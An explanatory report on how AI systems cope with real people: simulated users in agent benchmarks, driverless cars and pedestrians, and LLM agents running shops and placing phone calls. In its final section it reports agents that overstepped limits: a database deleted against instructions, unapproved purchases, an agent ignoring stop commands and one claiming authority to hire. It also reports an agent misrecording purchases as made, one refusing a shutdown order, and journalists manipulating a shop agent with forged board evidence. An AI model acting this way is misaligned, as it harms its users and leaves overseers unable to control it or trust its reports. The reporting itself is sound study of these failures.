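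OpenAI's 5.6 Luna had the highest scores on both complete and incomplete questions, but it lost 5.4 points on average when details were missing. Google's Gemma-4-31B ranked fifth on complete questions and lost only 0.7, although its results varied almost twice as much from run to run. Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma on complete questions but the same on incomplete ones. So at least one recent model can keep nearly all of its average score, but a buyer couldn't have identified it from its score on complete questions.

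### Simulated patients in the Oxford trial

These experiments on split requests used a user simulator, a program, now usually an LLM, that plays the user while researchers train or test another system. Simulators are much cheaper than human participants. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations for about $5,000. They think their simulated users were easier to deal with than real people, who may misunderstand the model, give up in frustration or never supply the last fact. But few people give out information in such small pieces, so the size of the loss in ordinary use remains uncertain.

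To compare simulated patients with real people, Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patient, ten times for each combination of scenario and model. They told it to use simple language, keep messages short and invent no symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with fewer than 34.5% for real people. They chose the right kind of help in 57.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for real people.

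The gap between simulated and real success rates varied, so researchers could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right kind of help or none did, whereas people given the same scenario disagreed. The simulator was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point rise in the simulated success rate went with a 10-point rise among people. For choosing the right help, the slope was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. For naming conditions, it was about zero or slightly negative, so the simulated results contained almost no information about the real ones.

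### Real customers in tau-bench

Simulated users are standard in tests of customer-service agents. One of the best-known tests is tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. An LLM plays an airline passenger or an online shopper and receives written instructions, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent talks to this customer, looks up and changes records in the company's database, and has to follow the company's policies. At the end, a program decides whether the agent passes by checking whether the database is in the expected state.

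*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real people with LLM simulators in the role of customer. The Carnegie Mellon University team recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 tasks, and three people from separate groups attempted each task. The team then gave the same tasks to 31 LLM simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so any difference in its results had to come from the customer.

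In one task, a customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human customer typed only a name and postcode, and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the details in complete sentences, explained that it didn't have the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. The person took eight messages and GPT-4o took three.

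Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of customer along four dimensions:

- Communication style includes length and politeness. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages and GPT-4o in 1.0%. People were polite in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%.
- Information pattern covers how much customers reveal and how early. UserLM-8B, a model trained specially to imitate users, gave 4.8 names, numbers or similar identifiers per message, and people gave 2.6.
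- Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt. GPT-4o sounded uncertain in 14.6% of messages, twice as often as people.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages and people in 8.4%, while people were more inclined to complain.

These figures are rough because they come from automatic searches for words and patterns. For instance, the program counted signs of frustration anywhere in a conversation, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

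### Scoring the resemblance

For each measurement, Zhou and colleagues calculated the agreement between a simulator's average M and the human average H with a formula called the Dice score:

agreement = 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

If people are polite in 20% of turns and the simulator in 60%, the agreement is 2 × 20 / (20 + 60) × 100 = 50. Equal averages give 100. Each dimension's score is the mean agreement over its measurements.

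The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores. Four are the dimensions above. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent afterwards. The human column in the table comes from comparing the groups of participants with one another, and shows how high a good simulator could be expected to score.

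| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 31.5 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 71.2 |

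DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators, scoring 76.0. It fell furthest short in communication style, which includes features such as the number of dashes in a message. An agent can probably cope with extra dashes, so the index may overstate the practical problem there. The information pattern probably matters more, because an agent has less to do when the customer volunteers everything it needs, but DeepSeek came closer to people in that area. Better general-purpose models were not reliably better simulators, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

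The index also has a weakness that matters for unusual people. It compares averages, so a simulator can score well without imitating anyone in particular. Suppose one customer in five says "please" in every message and the others never do. A simulator whose customers all say it in every fifth message would have an agreement of 100 without producing either kind of customer. It could also match the average frustration without ever producing a furious customer.

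Telling a simulator to behave more like a person does not always work. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it sounded uncertain in 13% of its messages, compared with 6% of people's. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers tried only one set of instructions, so a better one may exist.

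### The effect on agents' scores

GPT-5.2 passed 63.6% of the tasks with real customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and passed 77.8% with the most favourable ones. A company relying on such a simulator would expect its agent to fail about 22 customers in 100, when it would really fail about 36. Zhou and colleagues call the simulated version an "easy mode". In the experiment by Liu, Geng and colleagues, LLMs also expected people to gamble more rationally than they do. Here, they seem to play customers who are better organised and more patient than real ones.

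The study doesn't show which differences made the tasks easier. Participants may also have caused some of the human failures themselves, since someone who misreads the instructions and asks for the wrong flight can fail the task even if the agent does exactly as told. The researchers used an automatic check to remove careless participants. They reviewed 36 conversations that had passed the check and found 34 acceptable, so carelessness probably explains only a small part of the difference.

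Tau-bench's pass and fail grades don't reliably measure whether a customer was satisfied. Real customers considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as passes. Asking an LLM for its opinion instead doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings for human-likeness than the people who had talked to it did, and higher ratings for willingness to use it again.

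All the participants were paid to play a part, 89% of them spoke mainly English, and the two settings were an airline and a shop. According to Zhou and colleagues, a paper by Seshadri and colleagues (2026) examines demographic disparities in simulated users on tau-bench's shop tasks. Its title calls such users "unreliable proxies for human users". If a simulator imitates some groups worse than others, a company could overestimate how well its agent serves those groups, even if the overall success rate looked right.

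### What simulators are still good for

A simulator can repeat a conversation thousands of times while researchers change one thing, such as whether a request arrives in one message or five. People can't do this, because they remember the previous attempt. Without simulated users, Laban and colleagues could hardly have separated aptitude from unreliability. Simulators are also useful for early testing. If an agent can't help a polite customer who supplies every detail, there is little need to test it on impatient customers who leave details out.

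Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes easy and hard cases. Testers would report whether the agents ranked the same with people as with simulators. They would also improve and check the simulator with separate sets of human conversations, since a simulator adjusted to match particular people may resemble only them.

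## How do driverless cars cope with what people do on the street?

A driverless car usually can't ask a pedestrian whether she is about to cross, the way a customer-service agent can ask for a missing detail. It may have only a second or two to tell from how she moves. It also has to deal with people who never chose to use it, including a few who want to get in its way.

### From sensors to steering

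Driving programs generally work in four steps, and any of them can fail to handle an unusual person. The first is detection, in which cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) pick out objects around the car. These sensors may miss someone crouching behind a parked van to pick up her keys.

A driverless car's program assigns each object it detects a class, such as vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. A man riding a shopping trolley down a hill fits none of these well. The program uses the class to predict where the object will go, typically producing several possible paths, each with a probability. If a pedestrian turns back halfway across the road for a dropped hat, the predictions may not include that path.

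Finally, the program plans the car's own path by comparing the expected penalties of its options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hitting a pedestrian carries a penalty of 10,000 and slowing down a penalty of 5. If the program estimates a 1% chance that a man at the kerb will step out, keeping its speed has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the car slows down. If it estimates a 0.01% chance, the expected penalty is only 1, and the car keeps its speed. How the car treats unusual people therefore depends on small probabilities, which are hard to estimate because the records contain few examples of such people.

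### The Tempe crash

The best-documented failure of these steps killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car from Uber was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the program's successive interpretations of her:

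| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
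| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The program never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it stopped using her earlier positions. A single position doesn't show which way something is moving, so the program usually treated her as standing still. When her class stayed the same for long enough to show movement, the program predicted her path from that movement and the usual goal of the class. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally travel along it, so the program predicted that she would too, but she was walking across it.

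Classifying the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough either. The program assigned no goal to pedestrians who weren't near a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their speed and direction if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. An NTSB document quoted by Fortune (2019) stated that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Crossing there was illegal but tempting, because brick paving on the central reservation looked like a footpath and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

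The program detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking by one second, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the woman, and the design didn't allow hard braking just to soften an impact. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit her at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car could have stopped if the program had predicted the pedestrian's crossing when it first classified her as a bicycle. She was then nearly 50 metres away, and the car needed about 42 metres to stop within its normal braking limits. The operator could probably also have prevented the crash, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as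 a contributing factor. Uber later changed the program to keep an object's history when its class changes.

### The freezing robot problem

Uber's program gave too little weight to an unlikely movement. A program that tries to avoid every possible movement has the opposite problem. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) examines this problem in robots that move through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. This is called the freezing robot problem. A usable path typically exists even when the robot freezes (Trautman, 2013, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*).

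Suppose a robot has to cross a station concourse with 20 people near its route, and it predicts each person's movements separately, giving each a 5% chance of stepping in its way. The chance that all 20 stay clear is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, so a robot that moves only when it is 99% sure of a clear path will stay where it is.

Trautman and Krause found that the problem has little to do with how accurately a robot predicts each person's movements. If a crowd is walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, it will find no gap even if it perfectly predicts everyone's present course. People get through such crowds because others see them coming and make room. To do the same, a robot has to predict how people will respond to its own movements.

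This solution relies on a model that predicts people will cooperate. But someone reading a phone may not step aside, and someone who can't see the robot has no reason to. So the robot still has to check whether each person is making room, and stop if they aren't.

### Standing in front of a car that always stops

Some people refuse to make room on purpose. Suppose blocking a car is worth b to a prankster, being hit would cost him L, and the probability that the car fails to stop is p. If he thinks only about these consequences, he will block it when

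b > p × L

Being hit by a car is so harmful that even a small chance of it deters most people from stepping in front of a human driver. If the harm is 100,000 times greater than the benefit of blocking the car, a one in 50,000 chance of being hit makes blocking a bad idea. But if everyone knows that a driverless car will always stop, that chance is close to zero, and blocking is worthwhile for anyone who enjoys it at all.

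In January 2026, a man in San Francisco kept a robotaxi from moving for six minutes with three passengers inside. The car belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to the local news site SFist, which relays a New York Times report, he punched the windows and shouted at the passengers for "giving money to a robot". They called Waymo's support line, which told them to stay inside and could not override the car. The car drove off once he had moved far enough away. One passenger, Doug Fulop, stopped using Waymo at night.

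SFist also describes five people on e-bikes who surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles and tried to open its doors. The passenger said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and told him to hand over his phone or wallet. The car's outside cameras were also recording everything.

Waymo could make its cars harder to block by programming them to edge forward when someone is in front of them. But that person might be a child or someone who has collapsed, and a program that can't reliably tell them from an attacker could injure them. Cameras and prosecution can deter attackers without that risk, though they don't help a passenger during an attack.

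### What the crash figures show

The main independent evidence on Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by car insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's own, more recent comparison covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It uses human crash rates on the types of road where Waymo's cars drive, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where they drive most.

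| Type of crash | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious enough for most people to call the police | 68% fewer | not given |
| Any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | not given | 95% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | not given | 93% fewer |

The last row is the most relevant to unpredictable people. Waymo's cars had 7 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study of about the first 56 million miles found a similar reduction of 92%. The figures don't show how many of the pedestrians did something unusual, but cars that regularly failed to notice people crossing away from crosswalks would be very unlikely to have so few crashes.

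IIHS had to make driverless and human crashes comparable, since driverless car companies report tiny scrapes that human drivers would never report. The researchers read the crash records and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for police reporting may explain some of the variation between cities.

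About 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach police records, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to include them. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the adjustment doesn't explain most of the difference.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raises two other objections to the IIHS study. Waymo's cars didn't use freeways during the study period, and they often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The first objection doesn't apply to Waymo's own comparison, which excludes freeways for both its cars and human drivers, and the second doesn't apply to pedestrian injuries. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is a more serious limitation. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to compare its crash rates with those of sober drivers or taxi drivers. The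 figures therefore show that its cars crash less than the usual mix of drivers, but not that they are safer than a careful driver.

Both comparisons also depend on mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. Its competitors don't publish theirs, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

### Sleeping passengers and emergency scenes

Many of the cars' failures with people never appear in crash statistics. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* reports that Austin's emergency services received 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there. A taxi driver can shake a passenger awake, but Waymo's remote staff can only talk through the speakers and look through a camera. If the passenger doesn't respond, the staff often have to call 911. If they can't tell whether the passenger is breathing,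 Austin's dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls led to a hospital trip. Waymo says in Maxwell (2026), *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, that it has since cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

Emergency scenes pose a greater danger. A police officer may wave traffic across a solid line or back the way it came, contradicting the signs and the car's map. On 8 July 2026, the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), wrote to all developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The regulator rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and told developers to fix the problem immediately. That month, Amazon's robotaxi company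 Zoox recalled more than a hundred cars that had trouble recognising smoke, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

### Why low crash rates and odd failures go together

Human drivers cause many crashes through ordinary lapses, such as looking at a phone. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, told Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that Waymo's cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as his institute knows, don't speed. Avoiding these errors greatly reduces crashes, even if the car can't respond correctly at the scene of a fire.

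Many of the odd failures also end with the car standing still, which rarely causes a crash but can delay an ambulance. In Austin, the 99 calls about sleeping passengers amount to at least 4.7 per million miles, counting every mile Waymo had driven there up to June 2026. Its injury crashes in the city came to 0.52 per million miles, so the calls were at least nine times as common, yet they had no effect on the crash rate.

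Waymo's fleet drives so many miles that it often meets rare situations. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 22,600 years to cover the fleet's 271 million miles. A situation that this driver would meet once in 50 years would come up about 450 times for Waymo. This long tail of rare situations helps explain why NHTSA doesn't accept rarity as an excuse. A city's fire service also attends fires all the time, even if any one car rarely comes across them.

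The cars also share software, so thousands may repeat the same mistake until the company corrects it. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because they could enter closed freeway construction zones, a month after a recall over flooded roads. Shared software also lets a company correct the whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers have to learn individually. But as a company expands, its cars can meet new situations faster than engineers fix the old ones. By August 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars kept meeting situations they had not been prepared for.

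### What remote staff do

When a driverless car can't determine how to proceed, it can request help from a person in a remote office. This is a form of handover, in which a system passes a case to a person. The car usually still controls the steering and braking, and the remote assistant answers a question or approves a plan. Tesla is an exception because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

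Seven companies described their remote staff to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, but none would disclose how often those staff step in. For Waymo, staffing levels give a rough upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. If each assistant helps one car at a time, the average car can receive at most 1.4 minutes of help per hour (70/3,000 of an hour). The cars must therefore handle most of their driving alone, although 1.4 minutes is long enough for an assistant to answer several short questions.

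About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. Signals between them and the cars take an average of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. A car at 30 mph travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds, so remote staff can't be relied on to save a pedestrian who suddenly steps out. They are more useful when the car has already stopped and can wait for an answer.

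Remote assistants can also give a car the wrong answer. Senator Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Waymo had told Markey that its cars can reject such advice. But a car requests help because its software has low confidence in what to do, so it may have little basis for rejecting a confident answer.

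Remote help also works badly when many cars need it at once. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars needed one minute of help an hour at random times, about 50 would need it at any moment, and 70 assistants could usually keep up. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco stopped Waymo's cars across the city. More than 60 had to be moved, including some that were blocking emergency services. According to an SFist report that Maxwell links to, the cars had been asking remote staff for confirmation at intersections. If 500 cars had asked at once, at least 430 would have had to wait, even if every Waymo assistant had been available.

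## How do AI agents cope with customers, and when should they call in a person?

When a driverless car can't work out what to do, it usually stops and asks its remote staff. An LLM agent that runs a shop or makes phone calls often carries on instead, even though the other person may be haggling, joking or giving vague instructions. The most detailed public record of such an agent comes from a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

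### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop's first month, in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, had to run it at a profit. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the chat program Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, restocked the fridge. They also acted as its wholesaler, but Claudius wasn't told this.

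Claudius handled some unusual requests well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It turned down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others soon wanted metal cubes too.

The tungsten cubes caused the shop's biggest loss, because Claudius quoted prices without research and sold many of the cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them, and gave away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

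Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. This would explain the discounts, but not every missed profit. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, although the cans cost $15 online. An agent that was just too eager to please would have ordered them. Claudius also lacked basic tools, such as a system for tracking customers.

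Some errors were unrelated to customers' requests. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On 1 April 2025, it told them it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that an LLM can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this episode.

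### New tools and a manager

Anthropic then changed several things at once, as it explains in a second *Project Vend* report (2025). It moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It added a customer database, a web browser, a display of what each item had cost and a way to collect payment before ordering. It also told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before replying to a product request. Previously, Claudius had answered at once with a low price and an optimistic date. Anthropic counts this check among the changes that helped most. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

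A second agent, Seymour Cash, became the shop's chief executive, partly to stop Claudius from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which give up the whole price, while a discount gives up only part of it. Cash approved about eight in nine of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

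Both agents ran on the same model, which limits what a second check can achieve. If each agent lets through 30% of bad requests, 9% get past both when their mistakes are independent (0.3 × 0.3), but 30% do when they make the same mistakes.

These results don't show how much each change contributed. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so part of the improvement may have come from easier customers.

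The remaining failures often involved laws or authority that Claudius hadn't checked. A product engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at less than the minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, unsupported claims from staff led Claudius to announce that an employee had won the job itself. The project's overseers had to step in.

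### The Wall Street Journal's trial

In November 2025, Anthropic lent the shop to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. According to the newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), the first version, again based on Sonnet 3.7, enforced its rules firmly while only a handful of people were in the chat. The newspaper then opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. Some argued with Claudius for hours, and others made false claims about company rules. Claudius made everything free, first as a promotion and then to comply with an invented rule. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, gave them away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

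The second version used Sonnet 4.5, with Cash in charge, and for a while it rejected price cuts. A reporter then presented false evidence that the company's board had overruled Cash. Claudius warned Cash that the evidence seemed fabricated, and Cash at first insisted on confirmation from other staff. After the two agents talked further, Cash accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything was free again. A minimum price enforced by the payment software would have prevented this. Better lie detection would not have been enough, because the agents had already detected this lie.

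Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window, the limited amount of text an LLM can process at once, had filled up, making it easier for Claudius to lose track of its goals. This fits the change from firm refusals to giveaways, though the number of people pressing Claudius had also risen. The model had fewer safeguards than the Claude models available to Anthropic's users. The journalists were also trying to break it, and few everyday customers would send more than 140 messages to get a free snack, so the trial is a poor guide to how an agent would handle them.

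### Bigger shops in 2026

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden where agents make the decisions and people do the physical work. The café passed a Swedish labour inspection. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said he didn't think humans could run the original vending machine much better, but he has a stake in the answer and gave no figures. Anthropic had reported in December 2025 that its agents still needed a great deal of human support.

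About 25 journalists at Fortune tested another of the company's agents, Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to order firearms or edible insects, even when shown a forged letter. Getting dozens of requests at once did more harm than these attempts to trick it. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived barely in time.

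One journalist told Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. A shop can't operate for long if any customer can close it, so the refusal was reasonable if Vendo could tell a customer from its owner, but dangerous if it would have refused its owner too.

### Ordering at a drive-through

Drive-through restaurants test voice agents on far more people. Large chains have a harder time than small ones because their customers have so many dialects and ordering habits, according to Restaurant Business. In 2024, McDonald's ended a two-year trial of automated ordering with IBM at more than 100 restaurants. Fortune (2024) mentions several TikTok videos of wrong orders, but McDonald's said it still expected to use voice ordering in the future.

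In 2025, a widely shared video of a customer ordering 18,000 cups of water embarrassed Taco Bell. A simple limit on quantities would catch that prank, but a complicated order is harder to handle. For example, a driver might ask for three burritos, take the onions off one, change a drink, and then consult the passengers. Each phrase is normal, but the system has to work out which item each change applies to and which words are meant for the passengers.

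By September 2025, Taco Bell's system had taken more than two million orders, but staff still had to keep the line moving, according to McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025). McGraw Hill concluded that, for the moment, drive-through ordering looked like a task only people could handle. But by the end of June 2026, the system was running in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, with more to come, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*.

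Staff still help with many orders taken by voice AI. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* reports that when mystery shoppers posed as customers, employees stepped in on 3% of orders at the chicken chain Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at the burger chain Wendy's. The article focuses on Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles, and the chains have different menus and customers. A system could also have a low rate because it gets orders wrong without calling for help, so a fair comparison would need the error rate on orders that staff left alone.

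### Agents on the telephone

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can telephone American businesses to do things like book a haircut or ask whether an item is in stock. One employee found that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that the caller was an AI, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. To overcome such problems, Meta tried having human contractors place some of the calls, and turned this on for half of its employees. A Meta vice-president wrote that some tests with human callers suggested a success rate of 95% to 98%, compared with a "lower percentage" for AI calls.

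She didn't give the lower figure, so the size of the gap is unknown. If the business hangs up, the call also provides little evidence about how well Muse can hold a conversation. In *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026), a Meta researcher describes a call in which Muse got through a phone menu, waited on hold and resolved the problem with a customer-service employee. But more skill wouldn't help with a business that refuses to talk to machines.

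The human callers also caused problems. One tester learned only afterwards that a person had made the call, and worried about the information they had shared. Another found that the contractor had made a racist reference. Meta has temporarily withdrawn the feature and says it will release it only with proper disclosures.

Google had used a similar arrangement for Duplex, an earlier system that phoned businesses to make reservations and appointments. According to Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Duplex was designed to recognise when it couldn't complete a task and signal a human operator. In 2019, about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human caller, and 15% of the calls that began with the AI needed a person to intervene. People were involved in about 36% of calls overall (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15).

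### Sorting the failures

Agents also fail with people who aren't trying to trick them. A Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint describes how Muse organised a boy's birthday party. It handled the food allergies and party bags, but treated two guests with the same first name as one child. It also recognised only clear acceptances and refusals, so it counted a parent who wrote something like "Oh great, see you there" as not having replied. Another user's agent, from the start-up Instinct, bought her a bikini she hadn't approved. It normally sent her an approval link before charging her credit card, but using her store credit didn't trigger one.

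*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. It classes the Wall Street Journal's shop as a case of accumulated behavioural drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its role over many interactions. Several of its other categories fit the cases above. The last example in the table also comes from this paper.

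| Kind of failure | Incidents, out of 695 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does more than the user asked | 261 | Instinct's agent buys a bikini |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | Vendo records purchases it hasn't made |
| The user doesn't know who or what is acting for them | 88 | A contractor makes a Muse call |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | The newsroom shop gives away its stock |
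| An attempt to stop the agent fails | 42 | An agent keeps deleting emails after its user tells it to stop |

The counts don't show how common each failure is, because they depend on which incidents the press reported, and one incident can belong to several categories. Wang and colleagues also compared agents that worked largely alone with systems whose users took part at every step. All 12 kinds of failure occurred in both groups, but the consequences differed. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas an agent that could only report prices would have produced a list.

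### Why agents give way

The giveaways most likely happened because developers train LLMs to help whoever is talking to them. This works well for a chatbot, whose user is normally the person it should serve. In a shop, the owner wants a profit, but a customer's request for a discount still looks like a request for help. Anthropic compares its agents' business decisions to those of a friend who just wants to be nice.

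The agents also had trouble telling who was entitled to give them orders. An LLM receives its owner's instructions, customers' messages and any documents as text. Developers can label each part and train the model to give the owner's instructions more weight. But if a customer claims to speak for the board, the label on the message doesn't show whether that's true, and a human shop assistant would probably phone the manager to check.

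Written instructions are weak protection, because the agent weighs them against everything else in the text it is given. Wang and colleagues cite Replit's programming agent, which deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Limits built into the surrounding software are firmer, but they have to cover the right action. Instinct's approval link, for example, covered credit cards when it should have covered purchases.

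Other failures began with an ambiguous instruction. Shane Mac, the head of a start-up, had one agent with access to his bank accounts and another linked to his company's Slack. His employees received a message containing his account balances after an agent confused chat groups with similar names. He said it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Asking "Do you mean the family group or the work group?" would probably have prevented this, just as asking about the eggs would have saved $31.

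### When to hand a case over

Handover is worthwhile when the expected cost of the agent's mistakes is higher than the cost of using a person. Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $40 in refunds and lost business, and an employee can take over the case for $4. If the agent has a probability p of being wrong, letting it continue costs p × $40 on average. The company should hand the case over when

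p × 40 > 4, or p > 10%

An agent should call in an employee when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of the call. If a call costs $4 and a mistake costs $4,000, the agent should hand over any case with more than a 0.1% chance of error. If the worst outcome is a missing straw worth 50 cents, the agent should never call, because the call costs more than the mistake.

This calculation assumes that employees don't make mistakes. If they get a fraction q of cases wrong, handing over costs 4 + q × 40, and the threshold rises to 10% + q. The human callers in Meta's tests failed 2% to 5% of the time. If employees failed as often, the threshold would be 12% to 15%.

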